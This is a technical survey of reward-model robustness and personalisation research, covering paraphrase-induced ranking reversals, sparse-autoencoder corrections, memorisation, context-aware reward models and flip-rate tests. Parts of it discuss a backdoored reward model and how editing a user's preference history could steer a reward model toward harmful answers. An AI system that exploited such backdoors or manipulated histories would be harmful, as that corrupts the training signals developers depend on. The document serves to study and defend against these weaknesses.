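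These rates count only pairs that the model first ranked correctly, so an edit could not improve accuracy on them. This leaves few pairs on TruthfulQA, where Beaver-7B ranked only 14.4% correctly, and its 99.4% rate comes from about 155 pairs. A model that does so much worse than guessing may also have ranked those few correctly by small margins, which would be easy to reverse.

The search matters even more. If a single random paraphrase reverses a correct ranking 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent paraphrases does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A reversal rate of 41% after a search is therefore compatible with a much lower rate in ordinary conversation. The 41% figure is a better guide to what happens when a process searches for weaknesses, as reinforcement learning does when it adjusts a language model to raise its reward.

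### Detecting and correcting the reversals

The same researchers looked for signs of these reversals inside the reward models. A model represents its input at each layer as a list of numbers, its activations, and each number usually takes part in many unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates the activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input, and then reconstructs the activations from those features. In its standard form, it minimises

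loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|,

where a is the activations, â is the reconstruction, and each zᵢ is the value of one feature. The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. The researchers used 16,384 features, taken from the twelfth layer of each reward model.

For **detection**, they subtracted the features of one answer from those of the other and trained a small classifier on the difference. On HH-RLHF, it distinguished paraphrased pairs from unedited ones with 92% to 95% accuracy, while the same kind of classifier using raw activations reached only 51% to 56%. But the test included only paraphrased pairs whose ranking had reversed, so the classifier may have learned to recognise edited text whether or not the edit had affected the ranking. When a different language model wrote the paraphrases, accuracy for the Llama-based Skywork model fell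 from 94.6% to 72.5%, so the classifier had relied partly on the style of the first paraphrasing model.

There were two corrections, neither of which retrains the reward model. **Feature suppression** turns down 200 features that are unusually active in edited inputs. **Residual adjustment** adds a learned correction h to the score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + h(x, y).

The correction, h, is a weighted sum of the normalised features plus a constant. Training pushes the right answer in each edited pair at least 1 point ahead of the wrong one, and penalises any correction to unedited pairs. Unlike a prompt offset, h depends on the answer, so it can change rankings.

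The table shows results for paraphrases on HH-RLHF. The last column gives accuracy before and after the correction on RewardBench 2, a newer and broader test of ordinary ranking.

| Reward model | Correction | Reversed rankings restored | Correct unedited rankings kept | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama | Suppression | 29.5% | 85.8% | 87.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama | Adjustment | 20.5% | 93.8% | 87.0% → 87.1% |
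| Skywork, Qwen | Suppression | 44.0% | 76.8% | 83.0% → 59.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen | Adjustment | 33.3% | 93.5% | 83.0% → 83.0% |
| Beaver-7B | Suppression | 25.5% | 92.3% | 27.8% → 28.4% |
| Beaver-7B | Adjustment | 65.3% | 85.2% | 27.8% → 31.8% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | Suppression | 35.4% | 84.8% | 41.8% → 41.2% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | Adjustment | 26.6% | 98.1% | 41.8% → 43.4% |

Suppression badly damages the Qwen-based model, while adjustment leaves ordinary accuracy about the same or slightly higher. Still, the overall benefit of adjustment for paraphrases is doubtful. In the Llama-based model, it corrects 20.5% of reversed rankings but makes 6.2% of the correct unedited ones wrong. Counting only these two groups, it corrects more rankings than it makes wrong if reversed pairs make up more than 6.2 / (6.2 + 20.5), or about 23%, of the total. That share is plausible under attack but unlikely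 in everyday use.

Adjustment works much better against misleading remarks, where it restored between 81% and 100% of the reversed rankings on HH-RLHF. Suppression works better against the backdoor, where it restored 95.1% of reversals compared with 21.3% for adjustment. With 200 random features, suppression restored only 14.1% of backdoor reversals, so the choice of features mattered. For paraphrases, random features did almost as well as the chosen ones (34.8% against 35.4%). A paraphrase spreads its effect over many features, some of which also carry meaning that the reward model needs.

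### What reward models memorise

One possible cause of these reversals is that the training data favour superficial properties of an answer, which a rewording can change. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied which properties reward models learn from PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, another large collection of conversations in which users chose between answers. Their reward models received no information about the user.

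They measured counterfactual memorisation, which compares how well a reward model predicts a choice when the pair was in its training data with how well it does when the pair was left out:

memorisation = average P(y⁺ over y⁻) when trained on the pair − average P(y⁺ over y⁻) when not.

If a reward model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair but 0.3 without it, memorisation is 0.6. A high value means the model predicts this choice poorly from the other data alone. For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five, and all pairs from one user stayed together.

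They then described how the two answers in each pair differed, using 84 features such as length, politeness and emotion, along with information about the user and the source of the answer. They used a small neural network to predict memorisation from these differences, and Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among its inputs, to find which ones mattered.

**Length.** On unfamiliar pairs, the reward models favoured longer and more complex answers even where these were inappropriate. When a person had chosen the shorter answer, the models tended to get the pair right only by memorising it. In PRISM, the chosen answer in the most heavily memorised pairs was often very brief, sometimes a single word.

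**Model identity.** Answers in PRISM come from 21 language models, and the strongest predictor of memorisation was which model wrote the answer. The reward models had learned to favour the style of generally popular models, so they had to memorise the cases in which a less popular model won.

**User sampling.** In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users came from a second round of recruitment. They didn't differ from other users in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, so Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised an artefact of how the dataset was collected. Alternatively, these users may have had different tastes, which a general reward model can represent only by memorising their choices.

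The finding on length matters for personalisation because a reward model can fit each past choice of a user who likes short answers and still score long answers higher on the next question.

The model also memorised pairs where users strongly preferred one answer, which seem to need memorising least. In PRISM, training on such a pair greatly improved the model's prediction of the user's choice, but its predictions for unseen pairs of this kind were hardly better than for others. This is partly because the loss for PRISM encouraged larger margins on these pairs. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not encourage larger margins.

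Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, although one pass gave the best results on unseen pairs, so their models memorised more than well-tuned models would. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions, but nobody has repeated it with the larger models that developers now use. The study also didn't reword any inputs, so reliance on length and style is only a plausible cause of reversals after a paraphrase.

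### Crome

If reward models learn the wrong properties because the training data don't separate them from the right ones, a developer can add examples that separate them. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the properties that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these properties while changing as little else as possible. The original and rewritten answers form a new preference pair, which Srivastava and colleagues call a causal augmentation.

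Crome also pairs existing answers with an unrelated question and labels them as a tie, because neither is any use for that question. The loss for a tie with margin m is

loss = −½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest, at about 0.69, when m is 0, and rises to about 1.13 when m is 2 or −2. These ties discourage the reward model from preferring an answer for its length or formatting alone. Nobody has to list such superficial properties in advance.

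With Gemma-2-9B as the base and the Bradley-Terry loss, Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds answers from other questions to the training data, reached 83.5%. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from Safety, where it scored 84.1% against RRM's 73.1%. On Chat Hard, Crome scored about 3 points lower than RRM.

Srivastava and colleagues also rebuilt reWordBench, which had not yet been released, from the description in its paper. They report an accuracy gain of up to 9.1 points for a version of Crome that compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one. This version did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 edits, although its training included none of these edits. Much of the accuracy gain reflects Crome's higher accuracy in general. Crome's accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to its accuracy on the unedited pairs, and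 RRM's fell by 21.5%, so Crome was only slightly more stable.

The tie examples could harm a personalised reward model. Someone who wants brief answers might still prefer the shorter of two irrelevant ones, and training on ties would make the model reflect that preference less. The causal augmentations would be easier to adapt, since the list of properties could include what a particular user cares about. Srivastava and colleagues didn't try this.

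They did test whether Crome selects better text. Gemma-2-9B wrote several answers to each of 2,985 prompts, Crome and a standard reward model each picked one, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With 4 candidates, Crome's choice won 28.1% of comparisons and lost 13.9%, and the rest were ties. With 32 candidates, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. In both cases, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that had a winner. Its lead was larger with 32 candidates because the two reward models disagreed more often.

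## Stated contexts that should reverse a preference

A direct test of whether a reward model misses a change in context is to state the context, for example by telling the model who is asking, and check whether its ranking reverses. An experimenter can also show the model past choices that imply the context instead of stating it. Most of the experiments below add one of these inputs to a general reward model, and most of the users are simulated.

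### Choosing a context and judging within it

Two people who compare the same pair of answers often agree only about 65% of the time. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) attribute much of this disagreement to missing context. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. They therefore split the task into two steps, first choosing a context and then judging the answers within it.

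Let Δ_z be the true margin between two answers in context z, and Δ̂_z the reward model's margin. The prompt makes some contexts more likely than others, with true probabilities p(z) and estimated ones p̂(z). The overall margin is the average over contexts, Δ = Σ p(z)·Δ_z, and its error has an upper limit:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z)·|Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z|·|p(z) − p̂(z)|.

The first sum is the error in judging within each context and the second is the error in inferring the context. If the true context is c and the reward model settles on a single context ĉ, this becomes

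|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

Suppose a pharmacist asks about a drug's side effects without mentioning their job, and the reward model compares a technical answer with a plain one. The margins in this example are invented, and they are positive when the technical answer is better.

| Context | True margin | Reward model's margin |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist is asking | 2.0 | 1.6 |
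| A patient is asking | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The reward model infers that a patient is asking and returns a margin of −1.4, which favours the plain answer. That is almost exactly right for a patient, but the true margin here is 2.0, so the error is 3.4. Inferring the wrong context accounts for 3.0 of the error, because the model would have returned 1.6 with the correct context. The remaining 0.4 is the difference between that 1.6 and the true margin, and comes from how the model judges the answers.

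This reward model needs better evidence about who is asking. It would do very well on a test that stated the context, and more preference pairs from pharmacists and patients would hardly improve it. Giving weight to both possible contexts would help, though. If the model assigned a probability of 0.5 to the user being the pharmacist, its margin would be 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.1, which is far too small but ranks the right answer first.

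A more specific context makes it easier to judge which answer is better, but the context itself is harder to infer. In the extreme case, the context is "the user prefers the second answer", and the only task left is to infer it.

### The same pair under two contexts

Pitis and colleagues built RPR to measure the judging step alone. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all of the more than 20,000 examples in this dataset of reversed preferences, which Dou and colleagues later used. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Of the two answers, a student in a nutrition class needs the one with nutritional facts and history, while a student entering a business competition needs the one about the pizza industry.

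The context is either a criterion, which names the feature that matters, or a scenario, from which the model must infer it. The table gives ranking accuracy. The two Llama and GPT models are general language models that rate each answer, and the other three are trained reward models.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
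| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People (100 examples) | – | 97% | 95% |

A model that ignores the context still ranks the right answer first under one of the two contexts, so a model with 75% accuracy may miss the reversal in half of all pairs.

Mistral CARM is Mistral RM trained further on about 34,000 examples, many of them from RPR, so its RPR scores show what training on this format can achieve. The same training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on Multifaceted Bench, a separate dataset that uses system prompts as contexts.

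Even explicit instructions had a limited effect. Pitis and colleagues gave the models an artificial but unambiguous instruction, saying that they wanted bad examples and that poor answers should get higher ratings. On Chatbot Arena, UltraRM still agreed with the original human choices 71.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. Mistral CARM's agreement fell from 77.2% to 51.8%, but reversing every ranking would have lowered it to 22.8%.

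### Finding the context

When nobody states the context, it has to be inferred. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 infer a context for each Chatbot Arena pair from the prompt and the two answers, which raised Mistral CARM's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had chosen, but that figure is not achievable in practice, because the inferred context may give away the choice.

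Past choices are a more realistic source. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo choose between answers as each user would, and then had it reconstruct the profile from a few of those choices. Mistral CARM used the reconstructed profile to predict the rest:

| Profile given to Mistral CARM | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
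| Inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The true profile | 80.3% |

With 32 choices, the inference step lowers the score by only about 4 points. But the same model made the choices and interpreted them, which is probably easier than interpreting a person's choices. One profile was also below the average, reaching only 60.5% after 32 choices and 67.2% even with the true profile.

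A complete user profile can also make a reward model less accurate, because most of it is irrelevant to the question. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reward models and language-model judges about 200 statements of a simulated user's values, along with four style preferences. The best models chose the right answer less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, so adding true but irrelevant information about the user lowered it by about 25 points. Part of this gap comes from how the test was built, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly from the relevant statements alone.

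### A reward model that learns from demonstrations

Instead of turning past choices into a written profile, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a reward model to use them directly. Their model, ICRM, reads several preference pairs, called demonstrations, before the new prompt and answer. It outputs a utility u and a confidence s for that answer. For two answers, these combine into

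μ = σ(u₁ − u₂) and τ = softplus(s₁) + softplus(s₂) + 1,

where softplus(s) = log(1 + eˢ) is always positive. The first number, μ, is the usual Bradley-Terry probability of choosing the first answer. The second, τ, sets how certain the model is about μ. Together they define a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over all probabilities between 0 and 1, with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ. At μ = 0.75, its standard deviation is 0.19 if τ is 4 and 0.07 if τ is 40.

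With N demonstrations, the training loss for a pair is

loss = −(average of log P(y⁺ over y⁻) under the Beta distribution) + (λ/N) · KL(Beta distribution ‖ uniform distribution).

The first term raises the probability of the chosen answer, and the second pulls the model back towards having no opinion. The pull weakens as N grows. For a single pair, the loss is lowest at

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

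At λ = 0.1, the value that Hong and colleagues mostly used, this is 0.917 with one demonstration and 0.994 with 16. The formula depends on the number of demonstrations, not their content. The model has to learn from its training data how a set of choices should move μ. Its weights stay fixed after training, so new demonstrations change the estimate only as part of the input.

On RM-Bench, a test of general ranking accuracy, ICRM rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 70.2% with none, so on general preferences the demonstrations did little more than bring ICRM level with it. Adding demonstrations to the ordinary model's input lowered its accuracy to 67.8%, which suggests that a reward model has to be trained to use demonstrations before it can benefit from them.

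ICRM's advantage appears when the preference is unusual. Hong and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels in demonstrations from two datasets about safety, helpfulness and honesty, much as Wang and colleagues swap them in a user's history. With enough demonstrations, ICRM followed the reversed preference on up to 89% of new pairs, which a reward model with fixed preferences can't do.

**Mixed labels.** They also reversed only some of the demonstrations and checked whether ICRM reversed the same share of its rankings on moral dilemmas. The average gap between the two shares was 9.9 percentage points with 8 demonstrations and 7.6 with 64. Whether matching the share is desirable depends on why the labels conflict. If 30% of a user's choices are random slips, always following the majority predicts 70% of their choices, while following it 70% of the time predicts only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3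 × 0.3 = 58%. If the 30% come from particular situations, the reward model should identify those situations, which this test doesn't measure.

In another test, some demonstrations favoured answering harmless requests and others favoured refusing harmful ones. Increasing the share that favoured answering made ICRM better at recognising when to answer and worse at recognising when to refuse. But the two objectives apply to different prompts, so a reward model that can tell the prompts apart needn't get worse at one to get better at the other. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, some mixtures of demonstrations gave high accuracy on both.

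The penalty mattered more than the Beta distribution. On a separate safety dataset with 32 demonstrations, the gap between the shares was 25 points without the penalty and 10 with it. A version trained on demonstrations with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss had a gap of 26 points.

The result on reversed labels also shows how easily a user, or anyone who can edit their history, could make ICRM reward harmful answers. Hong and colleagues recommend restricting unsafe demonstrations, monitoring for misuse and keeping safety filters active whatever preference the model infers. In a personalised reward model, a high flip rate is therefore good only for preferences the developer is willing to serve. The demonstrations can't determine which preferences those are, because a reversed safety label has the same format as a reversed preference for long answers.

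### Whether choices are enough

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that such a model could not adapt to every new user, however many choices it was given. As in the reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues, users differ only in their weights, so the margin m is the weighted sum of the feature differences d between two answers. Let z be 1 if the user chooses the first answer and −1 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average of z for a given pair is tanh(m/2), which flattens as the margin grows.

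The analysis uses a transformer with one layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the architecture behind language models. The transformer averages z·d over the demonstrations and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix to estimate the user's weights. The fixed matrix can't undo the flattening for every user.

Suppose a user gives brevity a weight of 4 and warmth a weight of 1, and each demonstration compares two answers that differ by one unit in one of these. The average signal is tanh(2) = 0.96 for brevity and tanh(0.5) = 0.46 for warmth. If training tuned the matrix to users whose weights are near 1, the matrix multiplies both signals by about 2.16, giving estimated weights of 2.1 and 1. If one new answer is one unit briefer than another but three units less warm, its true margin is 4 − 3 = 1, but its estimated margin is 2.1 − 3 = −0.9, so the ranking reverses.

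Sun and colleagues prove that for some users and features, the simplified transformer's predicted probabilities stay wrong even with unlimited data. The proof establishes a limit of one fixed linear calculation. It doesn't support their conclusion that choices leave the reward unidentified, meaning that different rewards could fit the same choices. If a user chooses the brief answer 98.2% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives a margin of log(0.982/0.018), or about 4. Logistic regression can recover the weights from enough varied choices, and Hong and colleagues cite results that Bradley-Terry estimates converge on the true choice probabilities. Choices do leave the offset for each prompt unidentified, but it doesn't affect rankings.

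Response times offer a way around that limit. Sun and colleagues assume that a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one answer, and that a larger margin makes this faster. In that model, the average response time is tanh(m/2) / (2m), so

m = ½ · (average z) / (average response time).

The flattening cancels out. With a margin of 4, the average of z is 0.964 and the average time is 0.1205 (in the model's units), and together these recover the margin. The simplified transformer can then estimate any user's weights correctly, given enough data. However, the averages are taken over several people with the same preferences who judge the same pair, so one user who makes each choice once doesn't provide them.

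The experiments also used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. "Familiar" users come from the same population as the training users.

| Data | Model | Users | Choices only | With response times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | One-layer | Familiar | 93.6% | 87.8% |
| Simulated | One-layer | New | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| Simulated | GPT-2 | Familiar | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated | GPT-2 | New | 69.4% | 87.5% |
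| Human | GPT-2, 16 demonstrations | Familiar | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Human | GPT-2, 16 demonstrations | New | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The simulated response times come from the same decision model that the method assumes, which favours the method. GPT-2's poor result for new users without response times may also be due to its training on only two clusters of simulated users, rather than to a lack of information in the choices.

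The better test is the human data, which come from an earlier experiment where 42 people chose between pairs of foods, with each pair giving an equal chance of receiving either food. Adding response times raised accuracy for new people by 2.4 points with 4 demonstrations and 7.4 points with 16. The model's features came from each person's own ratings of the foods, so they already contained much information about that person's taste. Response times would be harder to interpret in a conversation, because they would include the time spent reading two answers of different lengths.

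### Context as a change in importance

The methods so far let the context change the reward in any way. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, propose a narrower role for context in robotics. A robot should keep its arm away from a hot stove but can ignore a cold one. The user prefers safety in both cases, but distance from the stove matters more when it is hot.

Their reward is a weighted sum of calibrated features. Each one adjusts an ordinary feature, such as distance to the stove, to the situation. When the stove is cold, for example, every distance gets about the same value. To learn the adjustment, the robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one, if either, it better respects that feature. It then learns the weights from ordinary preference queries about which situation the person prefers overall.

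With simulated users and a simulated robot arm, this method needed a tenth as many preference queries as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. With only 5 to 10 queries, it was up to 15% more accurate. These query counts exclude the 100 to 300 queries that each method used beforehand to learn its features. The simulated rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, as the method assumes. Its advantage was smaller when the context affected all three features instead of one.

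In the study with people, 12 participants each answered 100 queries about a robot's distance from a person and 100 about its distance from a stove, while it carried a utensil. They rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the original ones after as few as 25 queries, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100. They judged a display of what the model had learned, not a robot at work. Only 6 of the 12 shared the most common pattern for distance from a person, and only 7 shared the most common one for the stove. The effect of context therefore differed from person to person, which limits how much time one user's answers can save another.

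For this to work in conversation, a reward model would need features that people can name and judge separately, such as brevity, warmth and technical detail, and the context would have to change only how important each one is. The pineapple essays fit this well, since one assignment makes nutrition more important and the other economics. Setting a feature's importance to zero would also represent a situation that suspends a preference without ending it. *PairPref* (2026) tests assistants on such situations.

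The example of the pharmacist and the patient fits less well. If two answers differ only in technical detail, changing the importance of that feature can shrink the margin between them to zero but can't reverse the preference. Using "suits the reader's knowledge" as the feature instead would solve this, because both readers want more of it. But that would bring back the inference step, since the reward model would have to infer what the reader knows.

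## Reversing the user's past choices

The most direct test of a personalised reward model keeps the question and both answers the same and reverses only the user's recorded choices. The model's ranking of the answers should then reverse too. Wang and colleagues ran this test on personalised reward models that they had trained with the user's history in the prompt. Most rankings didn't change, but the users were simulated.

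### The simulated users

Two of the three datasets, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, come from Poddar and colleagues, who built them from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had rated for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user always chooses the answer rated higher on one of these qualities. UF-P-2 has two types of user, who choose by helpfulness or by honesty, and UF-P-4 has one type for each of the four qualities.

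As *CoPL* (2025) explains, UF-P-2 leaves out the pairs on which both user types agree. A reward model that has no information about the user can therefore predict only about 50% of the choices correctly. In UF-P-4, some of the user types often agree, so a shared reward model reaches about 58%.

The third dataset, *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024), contains eight answers from strong language models to each of 10,402 prompts. A simulated user's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the scores from ten general reward models, and users differ only in the weights. This produces more varied tastes than asking one reward model to score answers as different personas would. A majority of users preferred the same answer on only about half of the prompts, compared with almost 90% for personas. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users behave like real people.

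For each question, Wang and colleagues drew four past pairs from a pool of 100 and labelled them as that user would have chosen.

### The flip-rate experiment

Wang and colleagues started with the questions whose two answers a reward model ranked correctly. For each question, they made altered histories by swapping the chosen and rejected labels in some or all of the past pairs. The text of the history, the new question and its two answers stayed the same.

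Swapping the labels in a user's history doesn't always reverse the right answer. An altered history was therefore kept only if it fit the taste of at least one simulated user and every user it fit would choose the other answer. In UF-P-2, the two types of user disagree on every pair, so swapping only some of the labels gives a history that fits neither type, and only a complete reversal passes. In the other two datasets, a partial reversal can also pass.

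The flip rate for a question is the share of its valid altered histories that change the ranking, and the overall flip rate is the average over questions. Wang and colleagues trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, as reward models. Across both models and all three datasets, the average flip rate was 14.05%, so the models missed about 86% of the changes. Guessing at random each time would give a flip rate of 50%, so noise can't explain the low rate, which means that the rankings hardly depended on the labels.

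### What the models took from the history

The models might simply have ignored the history, but Wang and colleagues reject this explanation because the history greatly improved accuracy on the training data. These are the figures for UF-P-2, with test accuracy added:

| Reward model | Training, no history | Training, with history | Test, no history | Test, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.44% | 97.06% | 49.88% | 53.33% |
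| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.55% | 99.81% | 49.92% | 51.88% |

They conclude that the models use the content of the history, such as the user's earlier questions, but not the user's choices. The test figures suggest that the models used this content mainly to memorise the training data.

Each pair of answers in UF-P-2 probably appears twice, once for each type of user, with opposite labels. This would explain why the models without a history scored so close to 50% on the 832 test questions, where chance would typically move the result by 1.7 points. A model needs a history to fit both copies of a training pair, and it can do so because the two copies usually come with different past pairs. There are about 3.9 million ways to draw four pairs from 100, so the four past questions almost identify the training example, and the model can memorise the answer that goes with them without using the labels in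 the history. This doesn't help on a new question, because the past pairs for both types of user come from the same pool.

**Which data the flip test used.** Wang and colleagues call the questions in the flip test "evaluation" samples and don't name the split. An appendix lists flip rates next to test accuracies, which suggests that they used test questions. In that case the low flip rate and the near-chance accuracy are largely the same finding. Let a be the accuracy on UF-P-2 and f the flip rate. The model is right under both versions of the labels for a share fa of the questions. For another share, (1 − f)a, it is right only because its fixed ranking happens to suit this user. A fixed ranking suits the user half the time, so questions with fixed rankings make up 2(1 − f)a of the total. Together the two groups can't exceed 1:

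fa + 2(1 − f)a ≤ 1, so a ≤ 1 / (2 − f).

Qwen's flip rate on UF-P-2 was 6.83%, which limits its accuracy to about 51.8%. Its measured accuracy was slightly higher, at 53.3%, but varied by 1.9 points between training runs. If the flip test used training questions instead, where accuracy was 97%, the low flip rate would be direct evidence of memorisation.

Wang and colleagues also instructed the model, in both training and testing, to pay attention to which answers the user had chosen. With Qwen, this raised the flip rate on UF-P-2 only slightly, from 6.83% to 8.98%. On UF-P-4, it lowered the flip rate from 20.82% to 8.17% and the accuracy from 60.5% to 58.8%.

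### Turning choices into changes of weight

Their remedy is preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), in which the labels determine how the reward model's weights change. Test-time training means adjusting a few of a model's weights, the fast weights, while it processes an input. In each layer of a language model, a small network ends by multiplying a list of numbers, k, by a matrix W. P-TTT uses this matrix as the fast weights in every sixth layer. Every user starts from the same W, and the method then works as follows:

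1. The model reads each past prompt with its two answers and records k at the last token of each answer, as k⁺ for the chosen answer and k⁻ for the rejected one. A mask stops either answer from influencing the other's k.
2. Each past pair changes the matrix once:

   W ← W + η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Here v is a direction calculated from the weights that turn the model's final activations into a score, and η is the step size, set to 0.5.
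3. The model then scores the new answers without the history in its prompt, using the changed W only at the last token of each answer.

The update is a simple formula, so it doesn't need backpropagation, the compute-intensive procedure normally used to train models. P-TTT was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as reading the history in the prompt and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning the model for each user.

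In a simplified model with one layer, the past pairs change the margin between two new answers A and B by

Δ = c · Σ (kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻) · (k_A − k_B),

where c is a constant that depends on η and v. If c is positive, the history favours A when A differs from B in the same way as the chosen answers differed from the rejected ones.

Wang and colleagues prove that reversing all the labels turns Δ into −Δ. Reversing the labels swaps k⁺ and k⁻, which changes the sign of every term in the sum. Under the formula, the order of the past pairs makes no difference, but it can affect a model that reads the history as text.

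### Why some rankings still don't flip

The theorem covers the change in the margin and not the margin itself. Suppose that k has only two numbers, the first larger for brief answers and the second for warm ones, and that c is 0.5. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The user's one past pair has k⁺ = (2, 0) and k⁻ = (0, 1), a difference of (2, −1). The new answers have k_A = (1.0, 0.2) and k_B = (0.2, 0.6), a difference of (0.8, −0.4). The change in the margin is then

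Δ = 0.5 × [2 × 0.8 + (−1) × (−0.4)] = 1.0.

Whether the ranking flips depends on the margin before the model used the history:

| Starting margin | Change from the history | Margin with the history | Margin with reversed labels | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | No |
| −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −1.4 | Yes |

In the second row, reversing the labels reduces the margin from 0.7 to 0.1, exactly as the theorem predicts, but A still ranks first. A ranking that is correct without the history flips only if the history shifts the margin by more than its starting value. In the third row, the model is wrong without the history, so a flip is certain, because a history strong enough to correct the ranking pushes it further the wrong way when the labels are reversed.

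In the simplified model, reversing every label leaves a ranking unchanged only when the model already preferred the right answer and the history added little. A shared preference learned from many users, such as one for longer answers, could create a starting margin that four past choices can't overcome.

The theorem also assumes that every label reverses. Suppose four past pairs contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to a total change of 1.0. If only the last three reverse, the total becomes −0.2. A starting margin of 0.4 then falls to 0.2, which is still positive, so the ranking doesn't flip. The real models also have fast weights in several layers. A change in one layer alters the input to the next, so Δ may not reverse exactly even when every label does.

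### Flip rates and accuracy with P-TTT

P-TTT raised the average flip rate from 14.05% to 77.81%. Wang and colleagues also compared its test accuracy with that of other personalisation methods on the same two base models. PLUS has a language model summarise the user's past choices in words. GPO, VPL and SPL turn them into an embedding, and MRM adjusts a few parameters for each user. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026) describes a version of MRM that mixes the scores of two reward heads and adapts the mixture with one training step on the user's own pairs.

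Each cell gives the accuracy with Qwen2.5-0.5B first and with Llama-3.2-1B second.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 49.9% / 49.9% | 58.4% / 58.5% | 48.8% / 50.0% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3% / 51.9% | 60.5% / 60.1% | 51.1% / 56.0% |
| PLUS | 51.8% / 51.4% | 58.9% / 58.7% | 50.7% / 50.8% |
| GPO | 50.5% / 50.8% | 55.4% / 56.6% | 50.3% / 50.1% |
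| VPL | 50.2% / 50.2% | 57.7% / 58.6% | 50.1% / 50.0% |
| SPL | 52.7% / 50.6% | 58.8% / 59.2% | 50.2% / 50.1% |
| MRM | 69.6% / 70.7% | 59.4% / 62.3% | 58.2% / 57.4% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% / 74.5% | 64.0% / 64.6% | 61.3% / 62.5% |

P-TTT beat the best alternative in each column by 3.9 points on average. Among the other methods, only MRM improved much on the shared reward model. Like P-TTT, it uses the labels to change the model's parameters. In models this small, that seems to work much better than including the labels in the input. Nobody has reported a flip rate for MRM, so it isn't clear whether its rankings follow reversed choices as well as P-TTT's do.

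P-TTT's accuracy depends on how it updates the fast weights. When Qwen updated and applied them at every token instead of once per answer, accuracy on UF-P-2 fell from 75.4% to 59.5%. When the update came from a standard language-modelling objective, which ignores the labels, accuracy fell to 50.1%. Putting the history back into the prompt made almost no difference (75.8%).

The flip rate counts only questions that the model got right at the start, so 77.81% overstates how often P-TTT follows the user. Its average accuracy in the table is 67%. If the flip rates come from the same test questions, P-TTT was right both before and after the reversal on about 0.67 × 0.78 = 52% of them. The figure is about 8% for the models with the history in the prompt, and would be 25% for random guessing.

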